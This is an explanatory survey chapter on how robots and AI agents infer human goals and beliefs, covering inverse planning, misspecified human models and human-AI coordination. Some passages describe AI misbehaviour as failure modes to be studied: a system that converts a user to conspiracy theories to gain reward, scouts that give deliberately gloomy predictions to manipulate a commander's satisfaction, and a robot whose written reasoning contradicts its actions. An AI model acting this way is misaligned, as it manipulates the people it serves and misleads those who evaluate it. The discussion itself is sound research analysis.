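With 750 recorded searches, a network that learned about beliefs identified the target 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.6 per cent for a network that learned only about movements and targets. The gain was larger when the searcher could not yet see the target but had three similar objects in view. In those cases, with 450 searches, learning about beliefs raised accuracy from 51 to 58 per cent, while guessing would give 25 per cent.

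More data did not always increase the benefit. With 150 searches, learning to predict beliefs lowered overall accuracy by about two points, and with 9,000 it raised it by less than one point. Bianco and Ognibene suggest that predicting beliefs keeps the network from memorising its examples, which matters less when there are many of them. With very few searches, the network may memorise the beliefs as well.

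The method assumes that others search much as the robot does. In tests with agents that planned less carefully and took up to four times as long to find the target, accuracy fell by three or four points, and the advantage of learning about beliefs almost disappeared. These agents still used the robot's planning method, so they were much more like the robot than a person would be. Someone who looks for their keys in the usual places first, or forgets where they have already looked, would be a harder test.

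These numbers count different things, so we can't conclude from them that self-observation needs thousands of times less data than ToMnet. The 32 million are all the examples that ToMnet processed in training, whereas the 9,000 are separate searches, each of which can supply several examples. ToMnet also had to tell different kinds of character apart, while the self-observing robot learned from only one kind.

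### Helping with a plan that nobody could list

Laidlaw and colleagues combined a little data from people with a lot of simulation. Their assistant learned from a collection of Minecraft houses that most have floors, walls and a roof, which makes some building plans more likely than others. If all 10⁴⁰⁰ plans were equally likely, it would need about 1,330 yes-or-no answers to identify the right one. The assistant can also help before it knows the whole plan, for example by digging the foundation once the player has marked the outline.

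Their program, AssistanceZero, chooses an action as follows:

1. The network reads everything both players have done. It predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the player will do next.
2. The program imagines an action for the assistant and draws a likely action for the player from the network's prediction.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the plans it considers possible.
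4. It continues from the imagined result, repeats the process many times, and favours the actions that lead to the best outcomes.

A correct block earns one point and a wrong block loses one. If the network gives a 70 per cent chance that a position needs stone, placing stone earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the chance is 40 per cent, placing stone loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to wait or work on something it is surer about.

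AssistanceZero trained by playing with a simulated player whose plan the training program knew, so the program could correct the network's predictions after each game. A standard trial-and-error learning method failed at the same task because its early blocks were mostly wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and cut the number of blocks the simulated player had to place or break from 200 to 158.

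The human model is a simulated player, and the researchers compared several ways of making one. Two players learned only to build the house efficiently, without recordings, and one of these used an approximation of the noisy-choice rule. Others used the 18 recordings of people. The table shows how the players did when they built alone. Its probabilities are correct only if the paper's prediction scores use natural logarithms, as such scores usually do.

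| Player | Typical probability given to a person's actual next action | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder with noisy choices | 1 in 200,000 | 96% | 100% |
| Efficient builder that plans ahead | 1 in 940 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1 in 7 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitates and plans ahead | 1 in 7 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

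The efficient builders were much too fast and put too much probability on the best move. Even a model that spread its predictions evenly over the more than 20,000 actions that Minecraft offered in principle would have predicted people better than the noisy-choice builder did. This shows that the noisy-choice rule can fail badly when designers choose the rationality coefficient without looking at how people behave. It doesn't refute the rule in general, since a lower coefficient would have made the builder's predictions less confident.

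Pure imitation, by contrast, predicted single actions well, but its small mistakes accumulated and it often left houses unfinished. The player that worked best for training learned its habits from the recordings and used planning to keep moving towards the goal. Here the designers' knowledge of the task made up for the small number of recordings.

More data did not help an assistant that used it less well. The assistant that imitated human helpers had first trained on 10,000 simulated building sessions, but it built only about 3 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero built 26 per cent with the same simulated player.

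AssistanceZero did most of its computing before it worked with any people. In simulation, it performed just as well when it skipped the search and took actions directly from its trained network. But the method needed a simulator, a collection of typical goals and an exact way to score progress. Minecraft provides all three, but a robot tidying someone's living room has no blueprint to check its work against.

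### Letting a language model build the inverse-planning model

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, had a language model do much of the designer's work. Their program still uses inverse planning, but it chooses what to include in the human model as it goes:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and lists what happened and what people did or said.
2. It proposes the fewest hidden variables that might answer the question, such as what the person saw and what they believe.
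3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, and the program removes the unlikely ones.
4. It estimates how probable each step is, for instance how likely someone with a certain belief would be to act as this person did. Ordinary arithmetic then combines the estimates.
5. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program adds another variable or looks further back in time.

To decide when to stop, the program scores each model:

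score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of hidden variables)

The uncertainty is the entropy, which is zero when the answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The second term discourages needless complexity.

In one story, Kavya, a florist, sees some fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she thinks the roses are still fresh. The program first uses only the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believes. It cannot determine whether she saw the damage, so it gives each answer 50 per cent. The uncertainty of 0.693 and a complexity penalty of 0.04 give a score of −0.733, just below the required −0.693. The program therefore adds Kavya's goal and action. Someone who wanted a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to start arranging roses she knew were damaged, so Kavya probably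 thinks they are fresh.

At the same complexity penalty, a probability of about 64 per cent would have been enough to stop the program. The score is higher when a model gives a definite answer, whether or not the answer is right. If the language model wrongly rated an action as very revealing, the program could assign a high probability too early and never look for the missing variable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the program sometimes overlooks relevant variables, proposes irrelevant explanations, or misjudges the probabilities of similar ones.

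In question-answering tests, the program's own models scored 81 per cent on average, close to the 83 per cent for models that the researchers specified. The same language model scored 63 per cent when it answered directly. The explicit calculation clearly improved accuracy, and automating the design lowered it only slightly.

The researchers also used the program to guide a simulated helper in a household. In their example, the helper did nothing while its best guess about the other agent's goal had a probability of about one in three. Once it calculated an 81 per cent probability that the other agent wanted a plate and a fork on the table, it went to fetch the fork.

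With this approach, a robot designer does not have to list every goal in advance or collect recordings for each task. But the program's designers still decide which kinds of variable it may add, such as goals, beliefs and observations, and they took these from established models of decision-making. The probabilities come from the language model, which learned them from text about people in general. Each inference also takes several calls to the language model, which could be too slow or expensive when the person acts every few seconds. Removing unlikely explanations early helps, since a version that kept them all processed 53 per cent more text and was no more accurate.

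### Reading and changing beliefs inside a language model

A language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, may already represent what people want and believe. In *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to extract this information from small LLaMA 3 language models. In one test, the model read conversations in which two people divided food, water and firewood for a trip. A second language model received these activations and learned to answer questions about how much each person wanted each item.

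With the largest version tested, the decoder found the correct order of priorities for one person in 62 per cent of conversations, for the other in 70 per cent, and for both in 46 per cent. Guessing would give 17 per cent for one person and 3 per cent for both. A simpler method of reading the activations did little better than guessing, so the activations seem to contain the information, but extracting it seems to require a more complex method.

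The decoder was much less reliable when it had to identify beliefs, desires and intentions together, getting all of them right in only 15 per cent of cases. These models had at most eight billion parameters and are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what the largest current models can do.

The researchers then adjusted a model so that the decoder would read a chosen belief, desire or intention from its activations, for example that the other person most needs water. The adjusted model wrote the next line of the conversation, and three more capable language models judged whether this line or the unaltered model's was closer to what the person had really said. Excluding ties, the adjusted version won 67 per cent of the comparisons for the model with three billion parameters and 63 per cent for the one with eight billion.

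The correct beliefs and intentions came from labels in the dataset, not from the model's inferences about the conversation. The experiment therefore shows that a model writes more humanlike replies when given the right information about the speakers, but not that it could have inferred this information for a new user. Jafari and colleagues compared the adjusted model only with the unaltered one, so stating the same facts in the prompt might have worked as well. The method still takes preparation, because it needs labelled conversations and experts to write the questions and answers.

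A written record of the user is easier to correct than a model's activations. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a collection of workshop papers, describes SAMI, a software agent that has served over 11,000 users and introduces online students at Georgia Tech to others with similar interests. SAMI uses a language model to extract facts from students' posts and stores them in a knowledge base. If a student in Atlanta mentions being born in Seoul, SAMI may record Seoul as their current home and suggest the wrong people. In a newer design, when the student objects, the agent traces the mistake to the post, corrects the record and explains the change. This requires only one sentence from the student and no retraining.

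### When a robot's reasoning and actions disagree

A correct account of what a person wants helps that person only if it affects what the robot does. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that robots that take instructions in everyday language and carry out many kinds of task may produce a sensible plan and then act against it, or do the right thing for the wrong reasons. Both faults make the robots' mistakes harder to predict and trace.

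Suppose Nadia's household robot writes, "She thinks the scissors are in the left drawer, so I should tell her they have moved," and then hands her the tape without saying anything. An evaluator who reads only the written reasoning would conclude that the robot understood her. The robot could also bring her the scissors only because most people in its training data asked for scissors. It would seem just as perceptive until someone wanted the tape.

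Sinha and colleagues treat a clumsy action as a separate problem. A robot that means to pick up a bag of crisps and crushes them has misjudged its grip, but its reasoning may be sound. An experimenter can test whether a robot's reasoning affects its behaviour by changing only the belief, as *Where Do You Mean?* did with its replayed handovers. Jafari and colleagues' adjustments come close to such a test for conversation, since changing the information about beliefs changed the replies.

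This problem is less likely in the hand-built systems. The scouts calculate their routes from the same goal weights that they report to the commander, so the priorities they report cannot differ from those the planner follows. By contrast, Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that the belief reports of ToMnet's characters did not cause their actions, although both came from the same internal state. A network that learns from such reports may therefore learn to predict what an agent would say it believes, which need not be what guides its behaviour.

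### Counting the data that came before the user

A model that needs few examples from the user can still need enormous amounts of data beforehand. A language model, for example, may need just one sentence from a student, but it was trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Whether this matters depends on who has to collect the earlier data and how often they can reuse it. If a million households used a model trained on as many examples as ToMnet, that would be 32 examples per household. A team preparing robots for one unusual rescue mission could not spread the work of collecting data over so many uses, so a hand-built model like the scouts' has an advantage for that team, provided somebody can list the goals correctly.

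The earlier data also has to contain the kind of behaviour the robot will encounter. Sinha and colleagues observe that robotics researchers mostly collect and release examples of experts succeeding at a task, and they call for more examples of failure and of natural interaction with people. A robot trained only on successes would rarely have seen someone like Nadia open the wrong drawer. Even if its dataset were very large, it could then need more examples from her than a robot trained on a small dataset of people making ordinary mistakes.

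## Wrong assumptions about the person

A robot with a wrong model of a person can misjudge the person's goals. Earlier examples included a robot that ignored Ben's false belief and a pragmatic robot that watched someone who was not teaching. A robot can also be wrong about how people choose, which options they had, and whether their wants change.

### How people choose

Suppose a person on a grid can walk to a small prize three steps away or a much larger one six steps away. They plan only four steps ahead, so they overlook the larger prize and take the small one. A robot that assumes the person considered both prizes will conclude that they value the small one about as much as the larger one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use a similar grid to show how the noisy-choice rule can mislead.

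Suppose the far prize is worth three units more to the person than the near one, but the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the two are worth the same. With β = 1, and ignoring the effort of walking, someone who saw both prizes would take the near one 5 per cent of the time if the far one were worth that much more, and 50 per cent of the time if they were worth the same. After the person walks to the near prize once, the robot's probability that the far prize is worth more falls from 50 to 9 per cent. After a second walk it is below 1 per cent, so the robot would have done better to ignore the person.

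Chan and colleagues found that this can happen in simulation too. They changed the standard equation for planning ahead, one part at a time, to simulate people who were, for example, short-sighted, too optimistic, or convinced they could control chance events. A robot then watched these people in 20 small random environments and had to identify their rewards from 64 possibilities. When the robot knew how they planned, the type of irrationality made fairly little difference to its accuracy. When it assumed noisy choice instead, it lost much more accuracy, and in some cases it would have been more accurate if it had kept its prior.

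Some irrational people are easier to learn from than rational ones. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed. After watching them, the robot typically gave the true reward a probability of 25 per cent, the same as guessing among the four candidates. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the robot typically gave their true reward a probability of 50 per cent.

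The robot gains from this only if its model treats the driver as short-sighted, but the model does not have to be exact. In many of the tests, a robot that modelled the right type of bias at the wrong strength still did better than one that modelled the person's choices as noisy. So did a robot whose model confused a fixed planning limit with steep discounting of later rewards. But each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several that may interact.

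### Which options people had

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) introduces mistakes about the choice set, the options a person was choosing from, with the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shopper buys the more expensive of two packs because its flashy packaging is all they noticed. A robot that assumes they compared both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

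Suppose that a bargain hunter who sees both packs would buy the cheap one 90 per cent of the time, and a lover of flashy packaging who sees both would buy the flashy one 90 per cent of the time. A robot that initially considers the two types equally likely sees a shopper buy the flashy pack. If it assumes that the shopper saw both packs, it becomes 90 per cent sure that they love flashy packaging. If it knew that they had noticed only the flashy pack, it would stay at 50 per cent, since either type of shopper would have bought it.

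In a separate example, a robot learned the opposite of the truth about a simulated person who disliked both lava and long routes. The person could choose between two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot did not know about the rejected route and wrongly assumed that the person could have taken several others, all shorter and with less lava. The chosen route was worse than all of these, so the robot inferred that the person wanted to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible.

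Freedman and colleagues tested randomly generated mistakes of this kind on four grids. The table shows the average reward the robot lost by having the wrong list of options. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| The robot's list | Best option on both lists | Best option only on the robot's list |
|---|---|---|
| Has all the person's options and some extra ones | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Has only some of the person's options | 0.04 | Impossible |
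| Lacks some of the person's options and has some extra ones | 0.00 | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every category, so most mistakes did no harm. The average loss of 2.06 reflects a few very bad cases, the worst with a loss of 24.7. The figures of −0.04 and 0.04 are equal and opposite because the person would choose the same route from either list, so swapping the lists reverses the effect. The two kinds of mistake therefore cancel out if they are equally common.

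Real mistakes are unlikely to be random. In another test, the simulated person took the word "goal" to mean where a route has to end, so they never considered a route that stayed clear of the lava and ended elsewhere. The robot assumed they had considered and rejected this route, and it lost 0.67 as a result.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers give the robot a long list of options, and that the robot could check doubtful cases with the person. A long list makes the lava mistake less likely, but it does not help in the peanut example, where the robot's list was already too long. There, it would help if the robot asked whether the shopper had seen the cheaper pack.

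### Whether small errors stay small

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the goals a robot infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that both are possible.

The negative result applies when people choose from a continuous range, such as the positions of a dial. For any set of observed choices, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose goal weights are far from the robot's estimate. The squared error is more than half the maximum for the range of possible weights, and it has no limit if that range is unlimited.

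Suppose someone likes low settings on a dial but also likes a tiny range at the very top. The range is so narrow that it hardly affects their overall behaviour, but if the robot's only observation falls inside it, the robot will conclude that they like high settings. To construct this example, one has to know what the robot will observe and place the quirk exactly there, so Hong and colleagues think the problem is unlikely to arise in practice.

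Their positive result limits the error under certain conditions:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/*c*) × average KL(person's behaviour ‖ model's prediction)

GOMA also uses KL divergence to measure the difference between two sets of probabilities. The limit on the squared error grows in proportion to the error in the human model, as measured by this divergence. If better modelling cuts the divergence to a quarter, the limit on the squared error also falls to a quarter, and the limit on the typical distance between the estimated and true weights falls by half.

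The first condition is that a robot with the correct human model would recover the true weights from the same observations. The second is that the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of the weights, curves downwards everywhere by at least *c*. This must hold for both the real person and the model.

The second condition rules out actions that make sense at both ends of the scale but not in the middle. For example, a commander might take the short road because they care little about bombs and want to save time, or because they care a lot and want to reach a larger minefield sooner. If the two explanations fit about equally well, a small change in the model can switch the robot's best guess from one to the other. Hong and colleagues found a similar case on a grid of only nine squares.

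Real interaction will often fail to meet these conditions. Even with a perfect human model, a dozen yes-or-no answers would not determine the scouts' four weights exactly, and the limit does not cover error from too little data. The scouts also learn about only one combination of weights from a single answer, so the hill is flat in the other directions and *c* is zero. Varied proposals can make up for this, but if no scout ever offers to fetch gold, the formula puts no limit on the error in the weight for gold.

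The experiments avoided this difficulty because the robot had to infer only one number, such as the position of a landing pad in a computer game. For the most realistic test, the researchers collected games from ten people, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate this play and treated it as the true person. The robot's estimate of the landing position steadily improved as its model of the person moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation. This is encouraging, but the robot was learning from a blend of ten players rather than from one person it had just met. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the limit when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong answer without noticing.

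### When the robot changes what people want

So far the person's goals have stayed fixed while the robot learned them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, the next situation depends on three things:

*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

Here *s* is the state of the world, θ is the person's state of mind, which determines how they judge events, and *a* is the robot's action. Dashed symbols are values at the next step. An action can therefore change both the world and the person's opinion of it.

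In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects at first, so the system loses 100 points for the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one after that. If the system aims to satisfy whatever Bob wants at each moment, converting him gives it a net gain from the third step on. The system has done exactly what its designers asked, and Bob ends up satisfied, although he would have been appalled beforehand.

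Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of which wants the system should serve, and found a problem with each.

| Wants that count | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person had at the start | People cannot change their minds |
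| Those they would have had without the system | The system has no reason to help them develop further |
| Current wants, which the system must not alter | The system may be unable to do anything useful |
| Current wants, judged one step at a time | Tricks with delayed costs, such as clickbait, look good |
| One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| Every set the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable choice |

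Serving a person's original wants can go badly too, even though it sounds the safest. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

To make robots try to improve people's trust and satisfaction, Tsoi and colleagues propose a reward with two parts:

*R*(*e*, *p*, *a*) = ⟨*r*(task), *r*(satisfaction)⟩

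The first part depends on the state of the task, *e*, and the robot's action, *a*. The second also depends on the person's inner state, *p*, which includes their trust and expectations. The robot has to estimate *p* from cues such as posture or facial expression, and then balance the two parts.

A robot can make a person more satisfied by doing better work or by lowering their expectations. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that a robot might sometimes aim to exceed low expectations, because people enjoy being surprised by good results. Scouts that predict they will find one bomb and then find three may please the commander more than scouts that predict four and find three. If the scouts are rewarded for the commander's satisfaction, they have an incentive to make low predictions.

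The paper's evidence comes from a small case study with a four-legged Spot robot. Students were told to steer it either competently or incompetently, and observers who did not know which instruction each driver had received rated the robot's competence. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with the instructions. This shows that a robot's behaviour affects what people think of it, but the observers were mostly judging it correctly. The study does not show that a robot can safely improve someone's state of mind, or that it can change what they want.

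### What separates help from manipulation

Both papers justify modelling influence by arguing that robots influence people anyway. A tutor or therapy chatbot would be pointless if it left its users unchanged. Leaving influence out of the model does not prevent it, and the designer may overlook a system that has learned to exploit it. Carroll and colleagues add that it is already easy to train a system to influence people, but much harder to stop it from doing so as a side effect.

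This is a good argument for including influence in the model, but a much weaker one for rewarding the robot when the influence succeeds. A designer could have the robot predict how its actions will affect the commander's trust and use the prediction only to rule out some actions. Tsoi and colleagues suggest safeguards of this kind, such as a limit on how fast the robot may change someone's trust, but they have not built any.

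We can't tell whether a robot's influence is manipulation from its size alone. Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing how a person's wants develop when the robot acts with how they would have developed if it had done nothing. By this measure, converting Bob to conspiracy theories could look the same as persuading him to take up exercise that he dislikes at first and later enjoys, yet most people would call one manipulation and the other help.

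The last row of the table is a stricter test that Carroll and colleagues call "unambiguous desirability". Every version of the person that could result must consider the robot's behaviour at least as good as inaction. The conspiracy theories fail this test because Bob's original self objects to them. But the exercise also fails if his present self dislikes it enough, and a good deal of teaching and therapy might fail too.

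It seems more useful to look at how the robot brings about the change. When it tells Nadia where the scissors are, it changes her belief with a true statement that she can check, and it serves a want she already had. The gloomy predictions work only if the commander does not know why the scouts made them. A robot could therefore check whether its influence would still work if it explained it beforehand. The person has to judge this before the change, since Bob would approve of the conspiracy theories afterwards. The test is imperfect, because people also agree to things when they are tired or trust the robot too much, but it would allow the exercise and rule out the gloomy predictions.

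### Keeping several human models in play

A robot that is unsure how someone chooses can give each human model a probability and update it along with the person's goals. In the example with two prizes, suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that the person is far-sighted or short-sighted, and assumes that a short-sighted person would take the near prize 95 per cent of the time, whatever the far one was worth. After one walk to the near prize, it gives the right answer a probability of 41 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the robot that considers only far-sighted people. After a second walk, its figure rises to 44 per cent because two such walks suggest that the person is short-sighted, while the other robot is almost certain of the wrong answer.

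Chan and colleagues' results suggest that a few rough models may be enough, since getting the type of bias approximately right brought much of the benefit. The card-sorting learner already used models of biased teachers in a similar way. But the robot can tell the models apart only if they predict different behaviour in some situation it will encounter. In this example, it could watch the person start from a place where both prizes are within four steps. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some combinations of wants and ways of choosing predict the same behaviour in every situation, so adding more models won't help to separate them.

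### Noticing that no goal fits

A robot may also have a reasonable model of how people choose but not consider the goal the person actually has. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down so that it carries cups close to the table. The robot's list of possible goals does not include distance from the table, so it takes the push as evidence about other goals.

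Their solution is to estimate the rationality coefficient β together with the goal. If a person's actions look random under every goal, the most likely β is low, and the robot should learn little from them. Suppose a commander only wants the scouts to stay together, and so approves three detours to inspect devices and refuses a fourth. With β fixed at 3, the scouts would be 99.8 per cent sure that the commander was "thorough" rather than "hurried". If they initially think β is equally likely to be 3 or zero, they end up 75 per cent sure that neither goal explains the answers, and only 62 per cent sure that the commander is "thorough".

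The earlier *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) tested this approach in a user study with a robot arm. The approach significantly reduced unintended learning from corrections that the robot's goals could not explain, without making the robot worse at learning from corrections that those goals could explain.

The method can still miss a gap in the list of goals. If all four detours had kept the scouts together, the commander would have approved them all, and the scouts would have been 87 per cent sure that the commander was reliable and thorough. Bobu and colleagues point out that this becomes more likely as the list grows, because a long list nearly always contains something that fits a few observations. A low β also doesn't show whether the person is careless, is short-sighted, or wants something that is not on the list.

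### Asking about what the person left out

A robot that uses a single β for the whole task can miss that people attend to some goals more than others. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about a nearby laptop. The robot then can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or had too much else to think about.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each goal its own β. The program measures how much the demonstrations vary. If the cup is always upright but its distance from the laptop changes every time, the person was probably not attending to the laptop. The robot then says it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. When it combines the two sets, it relies on the new demonstrations for the laptop and the old ones for everything else.

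Twelve people tested this by guiding a real robot arm. When the robot named what it was unsure about, its learned reward improved by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best routes. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without an explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned so far.

The improvement was small and depended on how the program combined the demonstrations. When it weighted the old and new ones equally, the reward got worse even after an explanation. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Explanations did not reduce people's workload, and as many people preferred seeing what the robot had learned as preferred explanations. The study also gave the robot the correct gap each time, so it tested the question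 but not whether the robot could work out what to ask.

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with questions asking the person to choose between two routes. The robot keeps what it has learned about the goals that people demonstrated well, starts afresh on those they neglected, and assumes that irrelevant objects have a weight near zero. Its questions then automatically concentrate on the neglected goals. In simulation, this was up to 30.8 per cent better than the standard way of choosing questions, with the largest gains when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with people, the new starting point and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and using both worked better than using either alone.

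When the robot asks someone to focus on the distance to the laptop, the method introduces a new assumption that they ignore everything else. If they choose a route because it keeps the cup level, the robot still treats the answer as a preference about the laptop. The robot can also ask only about features already in its model.

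## Coordination without inferring mental states

Most remedies for a wrong model of a person replace it with a better one. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, argues that robotics relies too heavily on such models. He credits theory of mind with major advances but expects progress to level off if robots' social abilities rest mainly on working out what people think.

### Jung's case against relying on theory of mind

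Jung finds three assumptions behind most research on social robots, including research that never mentions theory of mind:

- Meaning flows from the inside out. Hidden states cause behaviour, so a robot has to work back to those states to understand it.
- Understanding is detached inference. An observer can work out what someone means without taking part.
- Behaviour has a fixed meaning, which a robot can find if it has enough information about the behaviour and its context.

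He rejects all three, drawing on research into how people make sense of each other in conversation. On this view, a raised hand becomes a greeting when the other person responds to it as one. People say "thank you" because a kind gesture calls for it, whether or not they feel grateful.

He therefore wants robots to learn policies for entering, sustaining and repairing interaction. Each action would partly test what is going on. Suppose a robot holds out the scissors to Nadia. If she reaches for them, a handover has begun. If she carries on with her work, the robot lowers its arm and tries something else, without first deciding whether she failed to notice or wanted the tape.

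The criticism fits some methods better than others. The programs that watched the food-truck and gem-maze characters were detached observers, but the scouts took part by making and revising proposals. In the soup-or-salad kitchen, waiting indicated soup only because of what each player expected of the other. These methods still rely on a hidden state, since they assume that the person's priorities exist before the interaction starts. That is less clearly true of someone who is still deciding what they want, and I think Jung has a point in that case.

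Jung presents no algorithm or experiment of his own, so his case that robots can manage without inferring mental states depends on his examples.

### What the driving example assumes

One of Jung's main examples is the self-driving car that Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) described in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Jung says the car models social dynamics rather than internal states. It takes account of how its movements affect other drivers. It merges in front of someone to make them slow down, or backs up slightly at a junction so that they go first, although nobody programmed these signals.

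But the car predicts people's reactions by treating each driver as a planner who maximizes a reward, which the researchers learned by inverse reinforcement learning. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that this reward is a weighted sum of features chosen by hand, such as the distance to other cars. If *x* is the situation, *u*ᵣ the car's actions and *u*ₕ the driver's, the car solves two problems, one inside the other:

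driver's response = the *u*ₕ that maximizes *R*ₕ(*x*, *u*ᵣ, *u*ₕ)

car's plan = the *u*ᵣ that maximizes *R*ᵣ(*x*, *u*ᵣ, driver's response)

Suppose the driver loses one point for braking and ten for a near-collision. The car predicts that the driver will brake if it merges, so it merges. This usual kind of human model makes the interaction rather one-sided because, as *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) points out, the modelled driver takes the car's behaviour as fixed and does not try to influence it.

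In Jung's favour, the car can use a reward learned beforehand, without working out what a particular driver is thinking. But *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) has the car nudge into a driver's lane to find out whether they are paying attention. Suppose the car starts with equal probabilities for "attentive" and "distracted", and its model gives an attentive driver a 90 per cent chance of braking and a distracted one 20 per cent. If the driver brakes, the probability of "attentive" rises to 82 per cent. If the car stays in its lane, it learns almost nothing, because both kinds of driver carry on as before.

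Eight people tried this in a driving simulator while either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. The car identified their state more accurately when it probed than when it only observed them. The probe is close to the action Jung asks for, one that tests the situation, but it works because the car infers a hidden state from the person's reaction. The researchers did not test whether people minded being probed.

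The researchers modelled a distracted driver by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions. This may predict the driver's reactions well enough, but someone looking at a phone does not care any less about crashing. A car that took the model literally would therefore misjudge the driver, as the shopping robot misjudged Ben.

Jung also cites language models, which produce sensible replies by predicting what plausibly comes next. This does not show that they work without inferring people's mental states, since Jafari and colleagues could read a good deal about people's priorities from a model's activations. Jung concedes that robots that use language models to choose their behaviour still interpret people as an uninvolved observer would.

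### Learning to cook with strangers

Better evidence comes from agents that learn to cooperate by practising with many different partners. Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" for cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without further training. They often test it in a version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can.

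*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced this test. Agents trained without human data played very well with themselves but much worse with a program that imitated people, because they had developed habits that worked only if the partner shared them. For example, two cooks can pass each other in a corridor if both keep left or both keep right, but an agent that has only met partners who keep left will block those who keep right.

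Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, dealt with this in two stages:

1. They trained 32 agents separately, each with a copy of itself, and saved three versions of each, from the beginning, middle and end of training. This gave 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill.
2. They trained a new agent to play well with all of these partners, which no longer learned anything themselves. The new agent had to adapt to them.

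The agent did much better when it had also practised with the unskilled versions. When it played with a program that imitated people, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 if the agent had practised only with fully trained partners.

The researchers then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the new agent, called Fictitious Co-Play, delivered significantly more soups than teams with any of the main alternatives, and people preferred it as a partner. One participant noticed that some partners moved out of the way while others got stuck.

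One of the agents it beat had trained with a model of human players. That model came from only about 50 minutes of recorded play, at the speed of the later games, so the result is weaker evidence against using human data than it seems. But it shows that an agent can work well with strangers without being given a theory of how people think. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a more recent agent trained with varied simulated partners also cooperated well with 40 people.

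An agent trained this way may still learn to anticipate its partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes checking this by having the agent predict the next state of the kitchen and seeing where it expects the partner to be. However, an agent can predict that its partner will step to the left without any idea of what the partner believes or wants.

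### Adding a guess about the partner's intentions

A single agent trained to work with every partner may learn behaviour that is acceptable with most of them but not ideal for any. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) instead trained several specialist agents and used inferred intentions to choose between them.

The program first sorts the practice partners into groups by how well they play with each other's teammates. If two pairs of cooks each score 10, then score 4 and 6 after swapping teammates, their similarity is (4 + 6) / (10 + 10), or 0.5. The program trains one specialist for each group. To predict a partner's next action, such as fetching an onion, it also trains one network for each group and a general one for all partners. During a game, it repeatedly checks which group's network makes predictions closest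 to the general network's, and uses that group's specialist.

With ten new simulated partners, this approach matched or beat a single agent in six of seven kitchens when the players could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In the hardest kitchen, its advantage grew as the researchers added practice partners.

It is less clear that the intentions mattered. Ni and colleagues normally used 44 intentions, which distinguished, for example, putting an onion in one pot from putting it in another. When they replaced the intentions with the game's six basic actions, such as moving left, the average score was similar, though somewhat lower. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from recognizing the type of partner and having a suitable specialist ready. Ni and colleagues did not test the program with people.

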